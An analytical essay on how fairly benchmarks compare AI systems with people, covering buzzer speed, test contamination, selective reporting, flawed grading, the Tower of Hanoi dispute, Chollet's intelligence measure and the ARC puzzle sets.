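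Good *Jeopardy!* players know most of the answers, so the fastest one on the buzzer often wins. A member of staff switches on the buzzers when the host finishes reading the clue, and anyone who presses too early has to wait a quarter of a second. Jennings and Rutter saw a light when the buzzers came on, while Watson got an electronic signal and pressed its button with a mechanical plunger. The two men could also try to anticipate the moment by listening to the host, which Watson could not do. But Watson's timing hardly varied, and Jennings thought no human reflexes could compete with it.

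The show helped Watson by leaving out clues with sound or pictures, which the machine could not have used. But Watson was at a disadvantage because it could not hear its opponents, and it once repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given. IBM had worried that the show's writers might design clues to trip Watson up, so an outside party picked the clues at random from games written for human contestants.

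All the players write down their answers to the last clue of each game, so they don't need the buzzer. Jennings and Rutter got both of these clues right. Watson got one right and missed the other, answering Toronto when the category was US cities. Two clues are far too few to rank the players, but a contest with written answers throughout would have compared their knowledge without also comparing their buzzer speed.

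DeepMind's AlphaStar had such advantages in December 2018, when it won all ten games against two professionals at StarCraft II, a war game in which players command armies in real time. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent. But DeepMind's limit allowed 50 actions in any five seconds, a rate of 600 a minute, and AlphaStar could use most of them in one short burst during a battle. It could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around. When DeepMind then made a version that had to use the camera, one of the professionals won a game against it.

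In October 2019 DeepMind reported on a new version of AlphaStar that used the camera and could take only 22 different actions in five seconds. It ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. The earlier version's speed had therefore exaggerated the first result, but AlphaStar could still play very well without that speed.

### Who has seen the questions?

Contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions, gives it an advantage that observers can't see. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible sign of it in results on the AIME, a mathematics exam for American school students. Language models did worse on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, but people did better, which suggests that the newer questions were no harder. The models may have trained on the 2024 questions, which had been public for longer. The comparison is rough because different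 students sat each exam.

Keeping questions secret helps protect a test, but somebody still has access to them. The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath from hundreds of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

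Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said the following month that a contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing this until around the time of the o3 announcement. He admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a set that OpenAI would not see.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. But access to the questions can help a company even if it never trains on them, because it can try several versions of a model and keep the one that solves the most. The right remedy is a hidden set of questions. If a model does much worse on these than on equally hard questions the company has seen, the difference measures the company's advantage.

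### Choosing which results to report

The public version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI's figure may have been higher for reasons other than contamination. It was for an earlier version of the model, and OpenAI may have used more computing power, a better harness and a different selection of problems. All these differences are legitimate, but a company that can choose its test conditions will naturally publish a flattering combination.

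Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, mentions a well-known case of selective reporting on Chatbot Arena. People on the site type a question, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the lead-up to Llama 4's release.

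Picking the highest of 27 ratings inflates the result. Suppose that all the versions are equally good and that chance variation in the votes gives each rating a standard error of about 10 points. The highest rating will then be, on average, about two standard errors, or 20 points, above the true value. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. Fresh votes collected after the choice would show how much.

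Chatbot Arena's operators disputed several of the figures and pointed out that any company could ask for private tests. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. Neither point removes the statistical problem. It would exist even if every company tested 27 versions, though it would then favour no particular company.

An advantage of this size matters most when the leading models have similar scores. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a 2026 study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated, meaning that the top models' scores had become hard to tell apart.

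### Faulty grading

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model has to repair the software, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. For example, a hidden test might require a particular function name that is not given in the problem.

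OpenAI chose problems that models failed, so the rate among the other 362 is probably much lower. Even if that rate were zero, 82 problems would be 16% of the benchmark, more than enough to change how the leading models rank.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Unfair tests lower scores and this contamination raises them, but the two faults do not cancel out, because a model that remembers the original repair can supply the details an unfair test requires, while one that works out its own correct repair will fail. The benchmark could therefore reward memory over skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. An independent audit would be more convincing, since OpenAI competes on this benchmark, but the conclusion did not favor anyone's models, including its own.

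### How common are these faults?

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether a difference was real or due to chance.

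More than a quarter of the benchmarks used whatever material was convenient. Bean and colleagues again use the AIME to show the problem. Students sit it without calculators, so its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a strict format, which is another source of unfair failures.

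The review covers articles up to 2024. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall picture. The review also measures how often benchmark builders neglected good practice, not how often their results were wrong.

Kearns, who also worked on the review, tried to measure construct validity with a statistical model. It assumes that a language model's size influences a few hidden capabilities, and that each capability influences several benchmark scores, which also contain measurement error. Earlier methods borrowed from psychology did not account for size, so the "capabilities" identified with them often mostly reflected size. Methods from computer science did not account for measurement error. On a large collection of public results, Kearns's combined model fitted better than the method from psychology and predicted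 scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the method from computer science.

Kearns argues that many benchmarks together can give a reliable estimate even if each has faults. This is true if the faults vary at random, but if a model has trained on every benchmark's questions, all its scores will be too high and averaging them won't correct the error. It may also be unclear which capability the benchmarks are measuring. Scores on several mathematics benchmarks may rise together because models are getting better at mathematics, or because they are getting used to exam questions.

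### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute about a test that may have been unfair to machines began in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long series of steps before they answer. They used puzzles because they could raise the difficulty without changing the rules, and because they hoped to avoid contamination.

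In the Tower of Hanoi, disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to transfer the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A simple rule works for any number of disks:

1. Move every disk except the largest to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the other disks on top of it.

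Steps 1 and 3 are smaller versions of the same puzzle, so the player applies the rule again. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2^n − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and with a few more disks they solved nothing. As the puzzles approached this difficulty, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Claude could make more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but went wrong after about four moves in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen fewer river crossings in training, and concluded that the models had no general ability to solve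 planning problems.

### The critics and Apple's reply

The most widely discussed criticism, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credited the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen's clearest point was about the river crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the test counted every answer as a failure. A perfect reasoner would also have scored zero on these cases, so the scores are not evidence of how well a model reasons.

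Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi required too much writing. At about 10 tokens (short chunks of text) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, so it cannot explain failures at eight. An early draft put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models write out the whole list of moves again after every move, but readers pointed out that they don't. Lawsen then proposed that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program instead of a list, several models wrote correct ones for 15 disks, but Lawsen ran only a few trials.

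In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers of more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They replied that models made their first mistake long before any limit, at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and that models already failed at the river crossing with three pairs, which does have a solution.

They would not accept programs as answers, because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compared this to a student who wants to use software in a mathematics exam, and cited the Chinese Room to show that someone can use a tool without understanding the problem. The concern about training data is a good reason to reject programs. But the Chinese Room cannot support preferring a written list of moves to a program, since Searle would also have said that a machine that wrote out all 255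 moves correctly did not understand the problem.

### What later tests found

Later experiments mostly counted against the idea that the models had run out of space. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models attempted the Tower of Hanoi in a single answer, and none of their answers was cut off by the output limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, but it still failed at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they struggled with as few as four disks, often moving them back and forth endlessly.

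The same researchers repeated the river crossing test with solvable puzzles. Gemini solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The larger puzzle is easier because one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, all of the same simple kind. Solving it shows that a model can find and repeat a pattern, but is much weaker evidence that it can plan.

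Models that have the rule for the Tower of Hanoi and still fail may just be making slips in applying it. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and one wrong move spoils the answer. The table assumes that every move is equally likely to be correct and that slips are independent.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer at 99% per move | Chance at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
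| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets 99% of its moves right would therefore seem to collapse at about eight disks, even though it was no worse at making a single move. This would also explain why giving it the rule made no difference.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that multiplying the chances in this way fits real results badly, because mistakes in one answer tend to be related. In their model, small inaccuracies in how a network weighs earlier text add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong symbol. Their formula depends on a rate of noise, r, and on how many kinds of wrong answer compete with the right one. With two kinds, it simplifies to:

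accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. So a sudden drop in accuracy does not prove that reasoning has collapsed. The full formula fitted most of the results from about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, though it failed completely in one case. Even a good fit does not prove that the errors arise as the formula assumes. Netrapalli also works at Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models.

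This undermines the main inference in a test of newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report sharp drops on nine kinds of puzzle. They assume that real reasoning would get worse gradually, so a sudden drop points to pattern matching. But the formula behind the table above, which they also give, predicts a sudden drop from slips alone. Their paper also includes a faulty solution to a puzzle about measuring 4 units with jugs that hold 3 and 5. The solution stops one pour too soon, with 2 units in one jug and 5 in the other. The checking program they describe would have failed this solution, although whoever wrote it presumably knows how to solve the puzzle.

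In *LEAD* (2026), Pushkin and Abbé tested models' ability to carry out a plan separately from their ability to make one. They gave models the best strategy for each puzzle and asked for one move at a time, with no record of earlier moves. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had already used a similar method, with several votes on each move, to solve a 20-disk tower in more than a million moves without an error.

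Voting works when mistakes are occasional. In another of Apple's puzzles, which involves swapping two rows of checkers, o4-mini got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time, so voting chose the wrong move. With 13 checkers on each side, a solution takes 195 moves, and o4-mini never succeeded by voting. When Pushkin and Abbé had it look eight moves ahead wherever its votes disagreed, it succeeded 76% of the time. Apparently it could find most of the difficult moves but didn't when asked for one move alone.

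However, the researchers supplied the strategy, divided up the work and kept track of the position. These successes show that the models could apply the rule at each step, but not that they could have organised the whole task themselves. Shojaee and colleagues were right that reasoning models of early 2025 could not carry out long, exact procedures without help, but they had much weaker evidence that the models did not understand the puzzles.

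### Performance and competence

In a 2020 article, the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to comparisons between people and machines. A machine may fail where a person succeeds because it lacks the ability, or because the test imposes a constraint that the person does not face. He recommended placing similar constraints on both before drawing a conclusion.

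One of his examples is images with tiny changes that make a computer mistake one object for another. People usually see nothing wrong, which may mean that computers see quite differently, or only that human eyes miss changes that a computer receives in full detail. When researchers built some of the eye's limits into their systems and showed people the resulting images for less than a tenth of a second, the changes affected people's answers too. In another experiment, people did better than chance at guessing what a computer had called images that seemed meaningless.

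Equal constraints can also strengthen the case that a machine lacks an ability, if it still fails after the tester has removed the unfair conditions.

Shojaee and colleagues did not give their puzzles to people. Even someone who understands the Tower of Hanoi perfectly would probably make a mistake if they had to write down 1,023 moves without touching a disk. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who welcomed Apple's results, accepted that many people fail with eight disks, but replied that we invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably. It is fair to expect that reliability of a useful machine, but requiring it as proof of understanding would rule out most people.

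Bean and colleagues found that only 32.4% of benchmark articles compared models with people. Without such a comparison, a reader cannot tell whether a low score comes from a weakness of machines or a badly written question. The people also need to be suitable and to get the same instructions, practice and time as the machine, because comparison with hurried volunteers can make a mediocre machine look superhuman.

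### When is it fair to move the goalposts?

Defenders of machine intelligence also complain that critics stop counting an achievement as intelligent as soon as a machine manages it. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is "whatever machines haven't done yet". Turing had made a similar point in 1950, when he wrote that people are not much impressed by a description of how a machine might do something supposedly only humans can do, because the method has to be mechanical and so seems rather base.

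The complaint that sceptics move the goalposts applies only to people who propose or accept a test and then reject it after a machine passes. When Watson won, Searle wrote in The Wall Street Journal that it did not know it had won. He was not changing his standard, because he had argued since 1980 that no performance could show that a program understands.

Critics who reject a test after a machine passes it are justified if they have learnt something new about how systems without understanding can pass. For example, one program got many answers right on a reading test by reading only the second sentence of each pair, which gave everyone a reason to trust the test less, whatever they thought of machines. Hofstadter could likewise point to Deep Blue's design when he stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. But critics are evading the result if their only argument is that the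 test must be too easy because a machine passed and machines do not understand, since that assumes what the test was meant to check.

Probability theory sets a limit on how freely either side can dismiss results. A person's estimate before a test has to equal the average of the estimates they would have afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is:

probability before = chance of a pass × probability after a pass + chance of a fail × probability after a fail

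In the invented example of a new test, 13.5% of systems pass. The probability of understanding is 67% after a pass and about 1% after a fail, and the average of the two, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the original 10%. So if a fail lowers the estimate, a pass has to raise it. The two changes can differ in size, because the less likely result changes the estimate more. But someone who treats a failure at the Tower of Hanoi as evidence that a model cannot reason must count a success as at least some evidence that it can.

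The same rule applies to those who defend the machines. If writing out the moves is only typing, as Lawsen suggested, then a model that writes out a million of them correctly has shown only that it can type. Asking for a short program instead of a list of moves also changed what was being tested. The program was a reasonable test of whether a model knows the rule for generating the moves, but models could have copied it from their training data, and it did not test what Shojaee and colleagues had set out to measure. Both sides would be easier to believe if they said before the next test which result would change their minds, and by how much.

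## Do unfamiliar problems rule out shortcuts?

Shojaee and colleagues rejected programs for the Tower of Hanoi because models could have copied them from their training data. A model can't copy the solution to a problem that nobody has published, so test designers have tried to test machines with new games and puzzles, and even with questions that no mathematician has answered.

### A game designed to defeat search

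After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the computer engineer Omar Syed wanted a game that people could learn easily but computers would play badly. He and his son Aamir invented Arimaa, which people can play with an ordinary chess set. Each side has, from strongest to weakest, an elephant, a camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits. A player wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board.

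A turn has up to four steps. A piece can push or pull a weaker enemy piece next to it. A piece next to a stronger enemy piece cannot move unless a friendly piece is also next to it. The board has four trap squares, and a piece on one of them is lost if no friendly piece is next to it.

ICGA's *Arimaa Computer Championship Challenge 2004* notes that players may arrange their pieces freely on their first two rows. This gives each side 64,864,800 possible set-ups, far too many for an opening book like Deep Blue's. The Chess Programming Wiki gives an average of about 17,281 possible turns per position, compared with about 32 in chess. With perfect pruning, a program that examines two billion positions can look 12 turns ahead in chess, but little more than four in Arimaa.

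Syed (2015) recalls offering $10,000 in 2003 for a program that could defeat the top human player at Arimaa before 2020. The program had to run on standard hardware, so nobody could win with a custom machine like Deep Blue. It also had to beat three selected players, each over at least three games. In the first match, in 2004, Syed beat a program called Bomb 8–0. The Arimaa website carried a prediction that people would stay ahead for years, but a program called SHARP won the challenge on 18 April 2015, with seven wins and two losses.

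SHARP's win shows that a game can be too hard for the search methods of its day without requiring anything like human thought. In *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, SHARP's programmer, David Wu, credits a more selective search and a better evaluation of positions. Deep Blue had also relied on search and evaluation. Arimaa was also no longer a new problem by then. Programmers, rather than SHARP, had adapted to it over 12 years of study. Wu later wrote KataGo, the Go program that a weak player can beat by luring it into forming a ring.

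To find out whether a machine can adapt, a tester could keep a game's rules secret until the morning of the test, then give them to a machine and a person and see how well each plays by the evening.

### Skill that somebody paid for

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) proposed a way to measure something close to this. He argued that skill at one task says little about intelligence, because builders can raise a machine's skill as much as they like with training data or with knowledge they put in themselves. A person who plays chess well must have learnt it using an ability that would also help with other things, but we can't assume this about a machine.

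Chollet separates the learner from the "skill program", the finished ability the learner produces. With SHARP, Wu was the learner and the program that won the prize was the skill program. Chollet thinks people who complain about moving goalposts often confuse the two, and credit a chess program with the intelligence of the researchers who made it. AlphaZero's training procedure is itself a learner, but it needed a huge number of practice games, which count against it in Chollet's measure.

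For a single task, the measure is roughly:

score = skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet defines the last three terms using program lengths. S is the shortest program that does the task well enough, and H(S) is its length. H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given x. L is the learner before training, and R is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples.

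- Priors are the share of the solution that the learner starts with: P = [H(S) − H(S | L)] ÷ H(S).
- Experience is the relevant new information that training provides. At each step t, the learner Lₜ receives data dₜ, and E is the sum over all steps of [H(S | Lₜ) − H(S | Lₜ, dₜ)] ÷ H(S).
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither L nor R supplies: GD = H(S | R, L) ÷ H(S). Chollet's text describes it as the share they explain, but his formula gives the share left over.

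The full measure covers many tasks:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here θ is the required level of skill and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. The sum covers every course of training that gets the learner to that level, and p is the probability of each course. A learner that often fails to reach the level therefore scores lower.

The table gives invented figures for three systems that always reach the same skill at one task, with ω × θ set to 1.

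| System | GD | P | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.10 |
| Skill mostly built in | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The slow learner's experience is above 1 because it needs the same information many times, and Chollet counts every repetition from which it can still learn. The builders' help lowers the third system's score in two ways. It increases P, and it reduces GD by leaving less of the solution for the system to work out.

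Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. In practice, Chollet advises comparing systems with similar starting knowledge on the same tasks, to see which needs less experience to reach the same level of skill.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet's measure fits understanding less well. Someone who took ten years to learn calculus may understand it as well as someone who took one, but the measure gives the second person a higher score because it rates how efficiently they learned. A test of understanding has to rate the result. Efficient learning is still useful evidence of understanding in the third sense, ability that carries over to new cases, because a system that learns a new rule from two or three examples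 cannot have relied on thousands of similar ones, unless it met them earlier.

### A small puzzle

Chollet also published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are supposed to require only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as what an object is, how to count small numbers, and what "inside" means.

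*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a simple ARC puzzle on a three-by-three grid. The examples below follow its rule, with each row written from left to right.

| | Row | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Top | black, black, grey | green, green, green |
| | Middle | black, grey, black | yellow, yellow, yellow |
| | Bottom | grey, black, black | red, red, red |
| Example 2 | Top | grey, black, black | red, red, red |
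| | Middle | black, grey, black | yellow, yellow, yellow |
| | Bottom | grey, black, black | red, red, red |
| Test | Top | black, black, grey | ? |
| | Middle | grey, black, black | ? |
| | Bottom | black, grey, black | ? |

The first example fits a rule in which the top row is green, the middle row is yellow and the bottom row is red. The second example rules this out because its top row is red. A rule based on the grey square's position fits both examples. Grey on the right gives green, grey in the middle gives yellow, and grey on the left gives red. The answer is therefore a green row, a red row and a yellow row.

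The test has only 27 possible inputs, so anyone who knows the rule could write down all the answers in a few minutes. It is hard to prepare for only because the solver has not seen the rule before.

Even so, a solver can get the right answer in an unintended way. Language models usually receive the grids as numbers, with 0 for black and 5 for grey. A model could read the three kinds of row as 5, 50 and 500 and learn which colour goes with each number. It would solve this puzzle but fail if someone changed the number for grey, a change that wouldn't affect a person looking at the colours.

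### Three sets of puzzles

A 2020 contest based on the first ARC set attracted 913 teams. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of operations that people had written by hand. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, later offered $600,000 for a score above 85%. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. Because no one had claimed the prize, the paper concludes that the solution did "not yet exist".

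Soon afterwards, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a different hidden set, and 88% with more computing power. People average about 64% on a somewhat easier public set. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) called o3's result remarkable and argued that the field needed a harder set.

ARC Prize released that harder set in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the first set. More than 400 people without special training tried them, and between them they solved every puzzle. ARC Prize recorded scores of 3.0% for o3 in May 2025 and 92.5% for a newer model in July 2026.

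ARC Prize had used hidden puzzles so that models could not memorise the answers, but it came to believe that companies' training had bypassed this protection, intentionally or not. A company can have a model invent and solve ARC-like puzzles, then check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this process can cover millions of puzzles, so a hidden puzzle may be new to the model but very similar to several it has practised.

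The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives some evidence for this. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching ARC's colour numbering. This shows that Gemini's training data included ARC material, though not how much of its score came from training on it.

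### A game without instructions

The third set, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and uses small games instead of puzzles with examples. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. Each game gets harder from level to level.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden, half to test companies' models and half for a contest. The hidden games use many ideas that do not appear in the public ones. To check that two games were different, the designers looked for a single program that could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. If they found one, they considered the games too similar.

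Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score compares the number of actions a machine takes with the number a fairly efficient person takes:

score for a level = (person's actions ÷ machine's actions)²

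A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits how much a machine can gain by taking fewer actions than people. When the test came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Success that takes many extra actions earns very little credit, so this score doesn't mean that the model completed one game in 200.

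### Two scores on the same day

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the hidden games, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra keeps nothing between turns except the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed, preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between turns, and condenses the record of a long game when it no longer fits.

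| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. Much of its difficulty in the standard harness must therefore have come from losing track of what it had already worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

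In March, ARC Prize planned to publish official scores only for models without a harness, because it thought a general intelligence should not need outside help. It had reason to be wary of harnesses. One from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another, apparently because the harness's built-in strategy suited only some games. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, manages the model's memory without adding any strategy. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

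The standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's, since all the models play under the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person who has played for 20 minutes remembers most of what happened without writing notes before every move. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

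Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol got its score in the standard harness, and acknowledges that the site's own coverage had made the same mistake. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's score.

The result cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

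ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change but did not claim that Astra had general intelligence. It wrote that every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, while the real world is much more open-ended. It had warned when the games came out that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so it did not change its standard after the result. But it also describes its tests as measuring the gap between machines and people. If a score below 1% was evidence of a wide gap in March, a score of 99.9% should count as evidence that the gap is narrower, and ARC Prize accepts this.

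### The right answer from the wrong rule

A score shows whether a model produced the correct grid, but not which rule it used. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rule as well. They used 480 simple puzzles from ConceptARC, which groups ARC-like puzzles by concepts such as "inside and outside". They judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

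In one puzzle, the intended rule was to find the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the numbers that appeared least often, sorted them and chose the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. In another puzzle, a person wrote that the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

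| | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, grids as text | 76% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, grids as text | 60% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, grids as text | 55% | About 19% |
| People, grids as pictures | 73% | About 7% |

By score alone, o3 did slightly better than people, but about a quarter of its correct grids came with rules that might fail on another puzzle about the same concept. The rule a model states is not always the one it used, though the grid matched the rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked. The equivalent figure for people is less certain because about 19% of their rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify.

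The comparison also gave the models lists of numbers, while the people saw pictures. People given the numbers might start looking for patterns in them too, and nobody has tested this. When the models received pictures instead, their scores fell sharply, but this time the scores understated their ability. With pictures, o3 found the intended rule in 40% of puzzles but produced the correct grid in only 29%, because it often made mistakes in drawing the answer after finding the rule.

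An unintended rule can still be reasonable, because two or three examples always fit many rules, and a solver with different experience might prefer one that a person would never think of. But the puzzles are meant to test whether a system has concepts such as "middle" and "top", and a system that succeeds by sorting colour codes has not shown that it has these concepts.

In *PotARCin*, three of the same researchers tested newer models on the first ARC set. They adapted the method of Mancoridis and colleagues, who had asked models to use concepts as well as define them. A model had to write a program for each puzzle's rule, tell valid examples from faulty ones, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The models solved 63% to 89% of the original puzzles, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%.

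Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time if its errors were independent. The researchers also ran most of the models at low reasoning settings, and no people took the five tests. On 50 new puzzles, however, the models passed all five only 1% to 8% of the time, so some of their success on the original set probably came from familiarity with those puzzles. *PotARCin* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly trained earlier or current models on the public puzzles.

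*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best openly available model tested got about 63% of individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on less than 24% of the puzzles. If a model had a 63% chance on each grid, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The best model's successes must therefore have clustered in certain puzzles, as we would expect if it had found a reliable rule for some and not for others.

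They also looked inside the models. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar internal patterns even when the puzzles looked different. The patterns corresponded more closely to these operations than to ideas such as "inside and outside". This suggests that the models had formed general concepts, though not always the ones the puzzles were meant to test.

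### Problems that nobody has solved

A puzzle's designer knows the answer, and a similar answer may already be in a model's training data. An open problem in mathematics has no known answer that the training data could contain. A single success is still hard to interpret, because the problem may have been easy but neglected, and companies that announce a solution seldom say how many other problems their model failed to solve.

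Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tried to correct this by choosing the problems first. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many hundreds of questions, and 652 were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who keeps a public list of them, picked 68 that he considered difficult and important. One is to find how many colours are needed to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour.

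Each model had one try at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so neither confident prose nor a judge's prejudice against machines could affect the grading.

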